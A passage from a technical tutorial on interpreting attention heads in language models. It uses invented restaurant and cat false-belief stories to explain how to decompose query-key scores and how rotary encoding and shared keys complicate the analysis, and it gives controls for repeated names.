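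These results are better support for reading attention than anything in the 2019 dispute, because the researchers checked the scores against interventions. The coefficients would also be a reasonable way to choose heads for the restaurant stories. However, the score adds up the importance of separate sources, so it can't fully represent an answer that depends on two sources together. For example, when Bob can observe Carla, the answer "coffee" depends on both the drink and the visibility sentence, and removing either could change the answer.

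Among the attention heads that Basu and colleagues had selected by intervention, some focused sharply on the answer in the passage. They used one of these heads to find the source of an answer, choosing the sentence where its attention weight was highest. This was more accurate than several other methods, including asking the model to cite the source.

But the same head also attended to the passage when the answer did not come from it. In another set of prompts, Basu and colleagues replaced the answer in the passage with something implausible, such as a dash. The head still focused on the replacement, but the models answered from what they had learned in training. When the researchers increased the attention to that position in the layers they had identified, the models gave the replacement as their answer 92 per cent of the time.

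A head in the restaurant story could behave in the same way. It might attend to "coffee" whether or not Bob saw Carla pour it, while other parts of the model determine whether the output is "coffee" or "unknown". The head would appear to retrieve Bob's belief in stories where he saw her, and we would need the paired stories where he didn't to show that its attention doesn't depend on what he knows.

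## Taking queries, keys and values apart

A head at the final position might attend to "coffee" because it matches the cup or the character in the question, or just because it is the most recent drink. A researcher can distinguish these cases by splitting the pre-softmax attention score into parts and tracing each part to components of the query and key vectors.

An attention head attends most to the positions whose keys best match its query. The value it receives from a position can depend on different information in the same residual stream than the key does, so the value needs a separate analysis.

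### Expanding the score

Because the residual stream is a sum, the score is one too. Let $y_m$ stand for the components at the reading position $i$ and $z_n$ for those at the source position $j$. Leaving out normalisation and position encoding for now, the score before the softmax is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \sum_m \sum_n \frac{(W_Q y_m)\cdot(W_K z_n)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

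Each term shows how much one component at the reading position and one at the source position jointly raise or lower the score. A component can be the output of an earlier head or feed-forward block, or a direction with a known meaning, such as an ordering ID.

For the restaurant story, the procedure could be:

1. Choose a head that interventions have shown to matter for the answer.
2. Save the components at the final position, at "beer" and at "coffee".
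3. Compute every term for both drinks, and subtract the terms for "coffee" from those for "beer".
4. Sort the differences by size, and check how many it takes to account for most of the total.

The subtraction is necessary because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. For example, a term that adds 5 at every position could be the largest in the sum without changing any attention weight.

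Constants can affect where a head attends, so they need similar care. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) expands the score using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a constant plus a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The expansion includes terms for pairs of features and terms that involve the constants. A term that combines a query feature with the constant part of the key is the same at every source position, so the softmax removes it. But a term that combines the constant part of the query with a key feature can differ between positions, so a head could attend to drinks in every story, whatever the question is.

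A single score halfway through Llama-3-70B-Instruct splits into about 6.8 million pairs, because the stream there is the sum of 2,560 head outputs, 40 feed-forward outputs and the token's embedding. Sparse features reduce the number, since 50 active features at each position would give only 2,500 pairs.

The explanation is simple if one pair accounts for most of the difference between "beer" and "coffee", but the difference may instead be the sum of hundreds of small terms that partly cancel. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, describe this as an open problem, because a head's behaviour can depend on the balance between positive and negative interactions at each position.

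### Ordering IDs as unit vectors

As an invented example of what an expansion can reveal, let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the ordering IDs for the first and second character, and $o_1$ and $o_2$ those for the first and second object. Suppose all four are unit vectors at right angles to each other, so each ID's dot product is 1 with itself and 0 with any other ID.

Bob pours the beer into the bottle, so the key at "beer" is $c_1 + o_1$. The key at "coffee" is $c_2 + o_2$. The query contains the IDs of the character and object in the question. We assume that the scores are already scaled and that the head can attend only to the two drinks:

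| Question | Query | Score for "beer" | Score for "coffee" | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and the bottle | $c_1 + o_1$ | 2 | 0 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| Carla and the cup | $c_2 + o_2$ | 0 | 2 | 0.12 and 0.88 |
| Bob and the cup | $c_1 + o_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Carla and the bottle | $c_2 + o_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

For Bob and the bottle, the score of 2 at "beer" comes from two terms, $c_1 \cdot c_1$ and $o_1 \cdot o_1$, and the other two terms are zero. We can also use these terms to test whether a real head ignores the character. If it had only the object term, a question about Bob and the cup would give a score of 1 at "coffee" and 0 at "beer", so the head would attend more to "coffee" even though Bob doesn't know what is in the cup.

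The full match avoids that mistake but can't by itself answer a question about Bob and the cup, where the correct answer is "unknown". "Beer" matches on the character and "coffee" matches on the object, so the head attends to both equally and delivers an even mixture of the two drinks. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not break the tie. Because the match is purely additive, something else in the model has to distinguish one full match from two half matches.

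An attention sink could do this. Suppose the head's weights multiply the scores in the table by 4, and the first token always has a score of 6. A full match then scores above the first token, at 8, and a half match scores below it, at 4. For Bob and the bottle, "beer" still gets a weight of 0.88. For Bob and the cup, the first token gets 0.79 and each drink only 0.11. Little information about either drink reaches the final position, so a later layer could favour "unknown" by default.

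The model could instead give each combination of character and object its own direction. A feed-forward block can do this because it isn't limited to adding its inputs. The query for Bob and the cup would then match neither drink and score 0 for both. But the softmax would still split the attention evenly if the drinks were the only positions available, so the model would also need another position to attend to. Alternatively, a later feed-forward block could detect the even mixture and turn it into "unknown".

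Prakash and colleagues stated their hypothesis about the model as an algorithm, in which the tie can't occur. The algorithm compares the character and object IDs as a pair and retrieves a drink only if both IDs match. It has no step for the case where neither drink matches, so it doesn't specify how the model reaches "unknown". Their interventions are also the evidence that ordering IDs exist. They show that changing an ID can turn "unknown" into a drink, but they don't show which of these solutions the model uses.

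### What the head delivers

The value has a simpler expansion because it depends only on the source position:

$$W_O W_V x_j = \sum_n W_O W_V z_n$$

Each term is what one component at the source position would add to the reading position if the head attended only to that source. When the head adds information about a particular word, multiplying the term by the unembedding matrix shows which word.

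The component that determines where a head attends can differ from the component that the head passes on. At "beer", the key might depend only on the ordering IDs and the value only on the drink. Replacing "beer" with "tea" would then change what the head passes on without changing where it attends. Moving Bob's sentence after Carla's would change the key at "beer" but not the value. Swapping queries, keys or values separately can test these predictions.

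Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own method, which searches for features that affect both the attention score and the head's output, even though the important features for each can differ. In the restaurant story, such a search could miss the ordering IDs, because they help the head find the drink but need not be part of its output.

The head may also change the information it moves. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traces an example in which a model trained to use few attention connections has to give the opposite of "large". Features related to "large" and "opposite" shape the key at the source position, and features related to large quantities shape the query. The value and output matrices then turn the representation of "large" into that of "small". Someone who looked only at the attention weights and the source word would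 conclude that the head copies "large".

If the head delivers an ordering ID, the unembedding can't decode it. A researcher can instead test whether a later head uses the ID in its query, by multiplying the delivered vector by that head's query matrix and checking whether the result matches the key at the correct drink.

Prakash and colleagues call this kind of retrieval a lookback. The pointer is the information at the reading position that forms the query, the address is the matching information at the source, and the payload is the information that the head moves. They hypothesize that the model performs two lookbacks in a row on the restaurant story. The binding lookback uses the character and object IDs to retrieve the drink's ordering ID as its payload. The answer lookback then uses that ID as its pointer to retrieve the drink itself.

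### Normalisation

In models such as Llama, the input to each head is the normalised stream $\Gamma x / r(x)$. The notation is the same as for the logit lens, except that $\Gamma$ now contains the learned multipliers for the head's layer.

The multipliers can become part of the query, key and value matrices. The size $r(x)$ is harder to handle because it depends on every component at once. Holding it fixed, as in direct logit attribution, makes the terms add up to the real score. But a component's term doesn't exactly match how much the score would change without that component, because removing it would also change $r(x)$.

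The size of the stream at the source position also affects comparisons between drinks. If the stream at "coffee" were twice as large as the stream at "beer", and both contained the same ordering-ID component, that component would contribute half as much to the key at "coffee" as to the key at "beer". Two positions can therefore differ in score for reasons unrelated to either character.

Qwen3 models also normalise each query and key inside the head, and Qwen2.5 models add a learned constant to every query, key and value. Before anyone interprets the terms a script produces, the script should confirm that they add up to the score the model computed.

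### Rotary position encoding

The expansion has so far ignored where the tokens are. Llama and Qwen models use rotary position encoding, often called RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. It divides a head's dimensions into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed. When the model takes the dot product, only the difference between the two positions matters:

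$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{\top} R_{j-i}\, k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Here $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation for the distance between the positions. If a query and a key both have length 1 and point in the same direction within one pair of dimensions, that pair contributes the cosine of the distance multiplied by the rotation speed. Suppose "coffee" is 15 positions before the end of the prompt and "beer" is 27 before it:

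| Rotation per position | Match at "coffee" | Match at "beer" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 radians | 0.07 | −0.90 |
| 0.01 radians | 0.99 | 0.96 |

In the fast-rotating pair, the same content produces almost no match at "coffee" and a strong negative match at "beer". A head that looks up characters or objects across a whole story should therefore do better with slow pairs, while fast pairs are more useful for finding a token at a particular distance.

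The expansion still works because a rotation is linear, so a researcher can rotate each component and then multiply. But the product of the query and key matrices no longer describes the head completely, because the rotation between them depends on the distance between the tokens. Adding a sentence to a story can therefore change a score even when the vectors before rotation stay the same, which is another reason to keep paired prompts the same length.

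### Rotary encoding and false-belief answers

A study by Yuheng Wu and colleagues, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in August 2025, links rotary encoding to performance on false-belief tasks. *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters* (Petrova, 2025) describes how the researchers looked for the parameters involved.

They first measured how much small changes to each parameter affected performance on false-belief stories. They then repeated the measurement on ordinary text and excluded the parameters that mattered for language in general. Changing the remaining parameters, as little as 0.001 per cent of the model (about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion), substantially reduced accuracy on theory-of-mind questions. Changing the same number of randomly chosen parameters had almost no effect.

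The sensitive parameters corresponded to the rotation frequencies that the models relied on most. Changing these parameters also altered the angle between the current token's vector and the first token's, which weakened the attention sink. Attention then spread to irrelevant tokens such as punctuation.

The invented head with a sink shows how this could damage answers about belief. If the first token's score fell from 6 to 2, that token would receive only about 6 per cent of the attention for the question about Bob and the cup. The two drinks would share the rest equally, so the head would output a mixture of the two even though the ordering IDs had not changed. Wu and colleagues did not study this case.

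Their results are weaker evidence that the parameters are specific to reasoning about beliefs. According to Petrova, the models also became worse at locating information in a text and at general comprehension. Answering a false-belief question requires the model to find the right part of the story, so damage to position tracking could explain the drop even if the model has no separate mechanism for beliefs.

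The random control can't rule this out. A stricter control would change parameters that are equally important for a different task. The researchers also found no similar pattern in a model from another family that doesn't use rotary encoding, but model families usually differ in other ways too, including their training data.

A useful control for the restaurant story would be a plain question such as "What does the cup contain?", with rules that let the model answer from the facts. If an intervention makes the model do as badly on this question as on the one about Bob's belief, it has probably damaged retrieval in general.

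### Shared keys and values

Many current models save memory by having several heads share keys and values. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, each layer has 64 heads and eight sets of keys and values, so eight heads share each set.

All eight heads in a group therefore have the same key at "beer". If one attends to "beer" and another to "coffee", their queries must differ. The heads also share the value vector at "beer", but each has its own part of the output matrix and can write something different to the residual stream. So an analysis of what a head writes should include the output matrix.

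Eight heads share the key at "beer", so replacing it changes the scores of all eight, and we can't tell from the result which of them matters. To test a single head, we can replace its query or its output, which directly affects only that head.

### Comparing weight matrices with causal subspaces

The score expansion requires activations from a particular prompt. Prakash and colleagues also tried a quicker analysis, which compares the weights of Llama-3-70B-Instruct with subspaces they had already found by intervention. They wanted to know which heads could read the pointer for the answer lookback and which could read the drink it retrieves.

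For the pointer, they took a layer's query matrix and scaled each column to length 1. They projected the result onto the pointer's subspace, split it by head and calculated one norm for each. If the columns of $S$ are the directions that span the subspace, and $\tilde{W}_Q^{(h)}$ is the part of the scaled matrix that belongs to head $h$, the score is

$$n_h = \left\lVert \tilde{W}_Q^{(h)} S \right\rVert_F$$

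The score is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A high score means the head's query matrix responds strongly to directions in the subspace. The researchers repeated the calculation with the value matrices and the subspace that contains the drink.

In both analyses, the heads that stood out were in the later layers. This agrees with the interventions, which place the answer lookback between layers 52 and 56 of the model's 80.

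The scores show that the weights line up with the subspaces, but not that the heads use those subspaces on the restaurant stories. The weights are the same for every prompt, while a head's attention depends on the keys in the current prompt. A head could have a query matrix that reads the pointer perfectly and still put nearly all its attention on the first token. The score also doesn't account for rotary encoding, so it doesn't distinguish a head that sends the pointer into slow-rotating dimensions from one that sends it into fast-rotating ones.

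A high score also has to be compared with a baseline. In Llama-3-70B, whose residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, a random $k$-dimensional subspace gives an average squared score of $k/64$ across the heads once the columns are scaled. A random 16-dimensional subspace would typically score about 0.5, so a head that scores 0.5 on the pointer's subspace would be unremarkable. Scaling the columns also gives every dimension of the stream the same total weight, including any that the layer barely reads.

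The value analysis has two further limits. The eight heads in a group share a value matrix, so they all get the same score. The interventions also located the drink at the final position, while the value matrix is applied to the residual stream at the drink's own position, so the comparison works only if the model represents the drink in similar directions at both positions.

The analysis can still narrow down the 5,120 heads using little compute. Expanding the scores of the highest-ranked heads on real prompts would show whether the pointer affects their attention, and removing those heads would show whether they matter for the answer.

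### Finding the features behind a score

We knew the ordering IDs in advance in the invented example, but in a real model researchers have to find the directions that produce a match. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses learned features to explain attention patterns. It adds the results to attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on the way to an output. Researchers can then follow both why a head attends to a token and what happens to the information it retrieves.

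*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for low-dimensional features that earlier parts of the model write into tokens and that attention heads later read. In the restaurant story, such a method could identify which earlier heads wrote Bob's ordering ID into the residual stream at "beer" and which head later matched it.

The method most directly useful for ordering IDs comes from Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. It needs no sparse autoencoder or other trained features. For each query $q$, the researcher chooses a key $k^+$ that matches on the property of interest and a key $k^-$ that doesn't, while keeping other properties balanced. Averaging over many examples gives

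$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^+)^{\top}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^-)^{\top}\right]$$

Interactions unrelated to the property should cancel in the subtraction. A singular value decomposition then splits the remaining matrix into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, ordered by strength. The number of strong pairs is an estimate of how many dimensions the head uses for the property.

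Lee and colleagues first tested this on small attention heads that they trained to match two known properties. The method recovered the right number of dimensions when the head had room for both properties. When the head had too little room, it represented them in overlapping directions, and the method could not separate them cleanly.

They then studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One experiment used lists of objects in labelled boxes, followed by questions such as which box contains the jam. A head could find the box from the object's place in the list, which is its ordering ID, or from the word "jam" itself, which the researchers call lexical information.

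They isolated the ordering ID by shuffling the list while keeping the queried object the same, and isolated lexical information by changing which object the question was about. They used 3,000 prompts with nine objects each and analysed nine heads that attended to the right box at least 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent by chance. The ordering ID usually took up two or three dimensions, and lexical information took up nine or ten.

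They tested these subspaces by swapping parts of the keys between the correct box and another box. Swapping either the ordering part or the lexical part moved some attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that both kinds of information help determine where the heads attend. But the researchers chose the heads by their attention and measured changes in attention, so the experiment doesn't show how much these heads affect the answer.

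The same subspaces can divide up the score at each position. Lee and colleagues split the query into an ordering part, a lexical part and whatever remains, then multiply each by the key. Here is an invented result for the question about Bob and the bottle:

| Source | Ordering | Lexical | Unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "beer" | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| "coffee" | 0.0 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
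| Difference | 1.2 | 1.7 | −0.9 | 2.0 |

The weights are again 0.88 and 0.12, but we can now see that both kinds of matching favour "beer" and something unidentified favours "coffee". In an example from Lee and colleagues, the ordering part wrongly favoured one box and the lexical part wrongly favoured another. These mistakes could be hard to see in the final attention weights. If the two subspaces overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever one the researcher removes first.

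These results also suggest that the restaurant example is too simple when it includes only ordering IDs. A head could find Bob's drink by matching his name as well as his place in the story. The box experiment didn't involve beliefs and used different models from those Prakash and colleagues studied, so we still need to test how much each kind of information contributes to answering belief questions.

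Applying the method to CausalToM would require new stories, because in the existing ones the first character always fills the first container. "Beer" therefore has the first character ID and the first object ID, and "coffee" has the second of each. Comparing the keys at the two drinks would yield a single subspace that mixes characters with objects. Questions about Bob and the cup would separate the IDs in the query, but not in the keys.

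One solution might be to mention the containers in reverse order before the action begins, as in "There is a cup and a bottle on the counter." If the model numbers containers by first mention, the bottle becomes the second object while Bob remains the first character, so the key at "beer" would combine $c_1$ with $o_2$. With a mix of stories with and without this sentence, we could measure how strongly a head matches the character separately from how strongly it matches the object.

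## Handling names that occur more than once

This false-belief story mentions one location more often than the other: "There is a basket in the room. John puts the cat in the basket and goes out. Mark takes the cat out of the basket and puts it in the box. John comes back. John thinks the cat is in the". The next word should be "basket", which occurs three times in the prompt, while "box" occurs once. If an experiment shows that the model uses information at "basket", the researcher still has to find out which mention it uses, and whether the model would have favoured "basket" anyway because it occurs more often.

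### What each mention can contain

In models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama and Qwen, all three mentions of "basket" start with the same vector, because the embedding depends only on the token. They begin to differ in the first layer, where attention adds information from earlier words. Under the causal mask, a later mention can draw on earlier ones, but an earlier mention can't draw on later ones:

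| Mention | What its vector can contain | What it cannot contain |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a basket" | The word and the start of the sentence | The cat, John and Mark |
| "in the basket" | John's action and the earlier mention | John's departure and the move |
| "out of the basket" | John's action, his departure and the removal | The box and John's return |

The last mention could therefore hold almost all of the basket's history, including that John was out when Mark removed the cat. Prakash and colleagues found that the model collects some earlier context this way in the restaurant story, where it copies the ordering IDs of the character and the object to the drink that follows them. But even if the model can collect information at a later mention of the basket, it may not do so.

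A probe may also do better at the last "basket" just because more of the story comes before it. Running the same probe at a neighbouring word, such as "of" in "out of the basket", helps check this because nearly the same text comes before that word. If the probe does equally well there, the information isn't tied to "basket".

### Heads that detect a repeated name

Much of what researchers know about repeated names comes from an older study of a simpler task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, examined how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John" in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such examples. They traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads, which together find the name that occurs twice and favour the other one. These are the main types:

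| Type of head | Where it writes | Where it attends | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | First "John" | The position of the earlier "John" |
| Previous-token | "went" | First "John" | A record that "John" came just before |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | A sign that "John" is a repeat, and where it occurred before |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Final position | Second "John" | Information that steers other heads away from "John" |
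| Name mover | Final position | "Mary" | The word "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | Final position | "Mary" | A signal that lowers the logit of "Mary" |

Induction heads usually continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "John went" and later "John", an induction head attends to "went" and raises the logit of "went". It can find "went" because a previous-token head has recorded at that position that the preceding word was "John". In the indirect-object task, the induction heads mainly help locate the earlier "John".

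Wang and colleagues tested what information the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on by replacing their outputs with outputs from other sentences. When the replacements changed the position information, the model's preference for "Mary" fell at least 88 per cent as much as when they replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads. When the replacements came from sentences with a different name in the same positions, the preference fell less than 8 per cent as much. These heads therefore pass on where the earlier mention was, and very little about which name it was.

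In the cat story, a duplicate-token head at the last "basket" would attend to an earlier "basket" whether or not any character had a belief about it. High attention between two mentions of a word is therefore weak evidence that the later mention contains any information about John.

### Heads that suppress a word

The S-inhibition heads suppress "John" indirectly. Their output becomes part of the name movers' queries at the final position, and the name movers then attend less to "John". The name's identity and its position both contribute, but position has the larger effect.

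Negative name movers directly lower a word's logit, and in this task that word is the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains this behaviour by studying one such head, in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that already occurs in the text, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers may favour a second "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything the head does except this, 76.9 per cent of its direct effect on the model's predictions remained.

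One mention of a word is enough to start copy suppression if the model is about to repeat it. In the cat story, a copy-suppression head could attend to "basket" and lower its logit just when "basket" is the right answer. The head would do the same in a story without John, but a researcher might mistake it for one that favours the cat's real location.

Copy suppression also makes experiments that remove heads harder to interpret. If a researcher removes a head that copies "basket", a suppressing head has less to suppress, so the logit of "basket" partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers from the indirect-object task and found that two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the recovery. Other heads took over the copying, and Wang and colleagues found that the same removal reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5 per cent.

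### When both names repeat

Wang and colleagues used their account to design sentences that should confuse the model. They added a middle sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice before the answer. As a control, they wrote the middle sentence about John instead:

| Prompt | Average logit of "Mary" minus "John" | Share of prompts where "John" scored higher |
|---|---|---|
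| Original sentences | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| One more mention of John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| One more mention of Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

Mentioning Mary one more time produced many more errors, even though it didn't change who gave the drink to whom. The control rules out the explanation that any extra sentence would confuse the model.

But these results also show that detecting a repeat is not enough to rule a name out. If the model discarded every repeated name, it would have no name left when both repeat, yet it still preferred "Mary" in about 77 per cent of the confusing sentences. Wang and colleagues saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and they acknowledge that they don't fully understand what the model does in these cases.

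GPT-2 small is far weaker than the models that can follow belief stories, so those models may not have the same heads. In any model, though, if one prompt repeats the believed location and another repeats the real one, a difference in the model's answers could come from the repetition.

### Three small weights and one large one

Suppose a head at the final position of the cat story can attend only to the location words. Each "basket" has a score of 2 and "box" has a score of 2.5. The softmax gives these weights:

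| Source position | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a basket" | 2 | 0.22 |
| "in the basket" | 2 | 0.22 |
| "out of the basket" | 2 | 0.22 |
| "in the box" | 2.5 | 0.35 |

The weights on the three mentions of "basket" add up to about 0.65, so the head appears to read John's belief when we sum the weights by word. A plot that marks only the top position would suggest that the head reads the cat's real location, because "box" has the largest single weight.

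Neither conclusion follows from the weights. A head that gave all four positions the same score would put 0.75 of its attention on "basket" just because the word occurs three times. The total of 0.65 is below that, so the head prefers "box" once we allow for the number of mentions. We can make the correction by subtracting the logarithm of the ratio of the counts:

$$\log\frac{a_{\text{basket}}}{a_{\text{box}}} - \log\frac{n_{\text{basket}}}{n_{\text{box}}} \approx 0.6 - 1.1 = -0.5$$

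Here $a$ is the summed weight and $n$ is the number of mentions. The result is the difference between the original scores, 2 and 2.5. When the mentions have different scores, the formula gives a kind of average weighted toward the highest scores, so a researcher should still look at the separate weights.

The sum matters because the head adds the value vectors. Suppose the value at each "basket" would raise the logit of "basket" relative to "box" by 2, and the value at "box" would lower it by 2. The head then contributes about +0.6 towards "basket", even though its query matches "box" best.

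The three values could also differ, since the value at a later mention is computed from more of the story. If the value at "out of the basket" lowered the logit of "basket" by 2 instead of raising it, the total would be about −0.3, and the head would favour "box" with the same attention weights.

Wang and colleagues summed the attention on both mentions of "John" when they compared the name movers' attention with their effect on the name's logit. This makes sense for a head that copies a name, because both mentions supply the same word. For a belief question, it is safer to report each mention's attention weight and signed contribution before the total.

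### How repetition affects the logit lens

Repetition can also raise the logit-lens reading for "basket" at the final position. The prompt ends in "the", and earlier in the story "the" comes before "basket" twice and before "box" once. An induction head that matched only the word "the" could therefore favour "basket" even if the story contained no information about what John knows.

A sentence that takes an object away can have a similar effect. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama-13B a list of objects in boxes and compared its output with and without an instruction to remove one of them. The instruction raised the logits of most objects in the text, including some of the removed ones. The logits of removed objects rose less than those of the others, so the removed objects moved down the ranking even when their logits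 went up.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the extra instruction helps the model recognise that the answer should be one of the objects. This fits their finding that the general shift almost disappeared in most of the models they tested when the prompt included two worked examples, which already make the task clear.

A researcher can separate belief from repetition in the cat story by keeping every mention of "basket" and changing only what John sees. If John "stays there" instead of "goes out", the right answer becomes "box", but "basket" still occurs three times. The number of mentions therefore can't explain the change in the lens difference between the two versions.

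### Tracking objects that move

Tang and colleagues also tested whether a model gathers up-to-date information about a named thing at later mentions of its name. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, gives instructions to add, remove or move objects, and ends with words such as "Box 1 contains the". They studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B.

In CodeLlama-13B, the vector at the final "the" had information about the box that the question asks about but no usable record of the other six. The researchers trained probes on this vector to test whether the model had a record of all seven boxes by the end, as it might if it updated its picture of the world while reading. Probes that predicted where each object was had an accuracy below 0.3 for objects that the prompt mentions, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the box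 that the question asks about had an accuracy close to 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

The model could still have kept a record of each box at the mentions of its number. A later "1" comes after all the earlier instructions about Box 1, so it could collect them. Tang and colleagues trained probes there too:

| Position of the probe | Model | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
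|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in an instruction | CodeLlama-13B | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in an instruction | Llama-3.1-70B | 85% | 51% | 15% |
| Box number in the question | CodeLlama-13B | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Final "the" | CodeLlama-13B | 89% | 63% | 57% |

Recall is the share of the objects in the box that the probe found, and precision is the share of its positive predictions that were right. Accuracy is misleading because any given box lacks most of the objects, so a probe can be accurate by nearly always predicting "no". The low precision suggests that the later mentions hold little accumulated information about what is in the box. However, the probes at the box numbers used only the last layer, where a vector mostly serves to predict the next token, so they could have missed this information in the middle layers.

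Tang and colleagues conclude that the models retrieve the relevant information from the text in parallel and combine it at the last token. Probes for a box's earlier contents peaked in about the same layers as probes for its final contents. If the models worked through the changes one at a time in successive layers at the final position, the probes for earlier contents should have peaked in earlier layers.

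Repeated names help with this retrieval. In CodeLlama-13B, some heads at the box number in the question attend to an earlier mention of the same number. They pass on information about the object's place in the order, which later heads use to find the object. So a match between two mentions may be part of how the model finds the answer, but it may also cause errors.

### Removal as a global tag

Removing an object works differently. Tang and colleagues found a signal in the residual stream, which they call a remove tag, that marks an object as gone. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could detect it at both "jar" and "2". The researchers then erased the directions that the probes used. Erasing them at "jar" in the early layers made the model name the jar again, but erasing them at "2", where the probes were more accurate overall, did not.

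The causal mask helps explain why this tag isn't tied to the box in the instruction. "Jar" comes before "Box 2", so the vector at "jar" is the same whether "Box 2" or "Box 5" follows. A tag at that position can mark the jar as removed, but it can't encode which box the jar was removed from.

A tag like this should cause mistakes when the box matters. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three situations and measured how often the model wrongly treated the object as gone from every box:

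| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, but the instruction removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the instruction removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| One instruction removes a peach and the next puts it in a different box | 62% | 1% |

The prompts with two pills are the best evidence for a global tag, because the instruction makes sense and the other pill clearly stays in Box 3. An instruction to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it is strange, and a model might reasonably treat it as a mistake about the box. When the model left out the other pill, erasing the tag brought the pill back in 73 per cent of cases for CodeLlama-13B and 74 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B. These figures are from the single best layer, so they are probably somewhat too high.

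Llama-3.1-70B almost never left out the peach when a later instruction put it back. The later instruction must somehow override the tag in this model, which often doesn't happen in CodeLlama-13B.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to better models. With no worked examples and one change to the box being asked about, CodeLlama-13B gave the exact contents only 12.6 per cent of the time, even excluding empty boxes. Many experiments therefore used only prompts where its first predicted object was right. Llama-3.1-70B was right 91.3 per cent of the time with two worked examples but 28.8 per cent without them, and the probes used prompts without examples.

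### What a global tag could mean for a false belief

Tang and colleagues did not test beliefs, so applying their results to the cat story is an inference. If the prompt ends "John thinks the basket contains the", the right answer is "cat", because John missed the move. If the model puts a global remove tag on "cat" in "Mark takes the cat out of the basket", that tag would make "cat" less likely and push the answer towards the facts.

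The question comes after the tagged word, so the tag would also be the same if the question were about Mark, who knows the cat has gone. To answer correctly about both characters, the model would need something at the question or the final position that controls whether the tag takes effect.

The original prompt asks for a location, so the answer is a container, and a tag on "cat" wouldn't directly lower the logit of "basket". We don't know whether models also tag the place an object leaves. If they do, "basket" would become less likely in every question about the cat, including the one where "basket" is correct.

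Models that answer false-belief questions well must somehow keep the old location available. Sahin's senior thesis, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2026), identifies attention heads that track whether an initial representation differs from the current state of the world. These heads affected the answer whether the representation was a character's belief or a photograph, and separate heads in later layers retrieved the answer word. If this is right, a model could preserve the old location with a general mechanism for outdated information.

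A researcher could test for a global tag by erasing it at "cat" in the move sentence, then asking the model what John thinks the basket contains, what Mark thinks it contains and what it really contains. If the tag is global, "cat" should become more likely as the answer to all three questions. If erasing it changes only the answers about Mark and reality, the model has some way to keep the tag from affecting its answer about John's belief.

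Since models have been found to combine information at the last token, there may be no mention of "basket" that holds John's current belief. Different words could carry the information that he put the cat there and that Mark removed it, and the model might combine the two only at the final position.

### Controls for repeated names

The simplest control is to mention both locations equally often, as Trott and colleagues did. In the cat story, we can delete "There is a basket in the room" and add "Mark closes the box" after the move, so that each location is mentioned twice. A third version can describe the same events using "basket" once and "box" three times. An effect of John's belief should remain in all three versions, while an effect of repetition should weaken in the second and reverse in the third.

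Replacing a repeated word with a pronoun removes the repetition but keeps the event. "Mark takes the cat out of there" means the same as the original sentence, but a duplicate-token head has no third "basket" to match. "There" is better than "it" because the next clause uses "it" for the cat. The model may store information about the basket at "there", so the analysis should include that position too. The change also shortens the prompt by one token, so both stories in a swap need the same wording.

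Exchanging "basket" and "box" throughout the story can separate the effect of the word from the effect of its role. The cat then starts in the box, and "box" occurs three times. An effect tied to the original location should move to "box", while a general preference for the word "basket" should not. The number of mentions moves with the role, so we also need the versions with different counts to separate those two. Replacing only one "basket" with "hamper" breaks the exact match while keeping the meaning, but both words are then acceptable answers, so we should add their probabilities.

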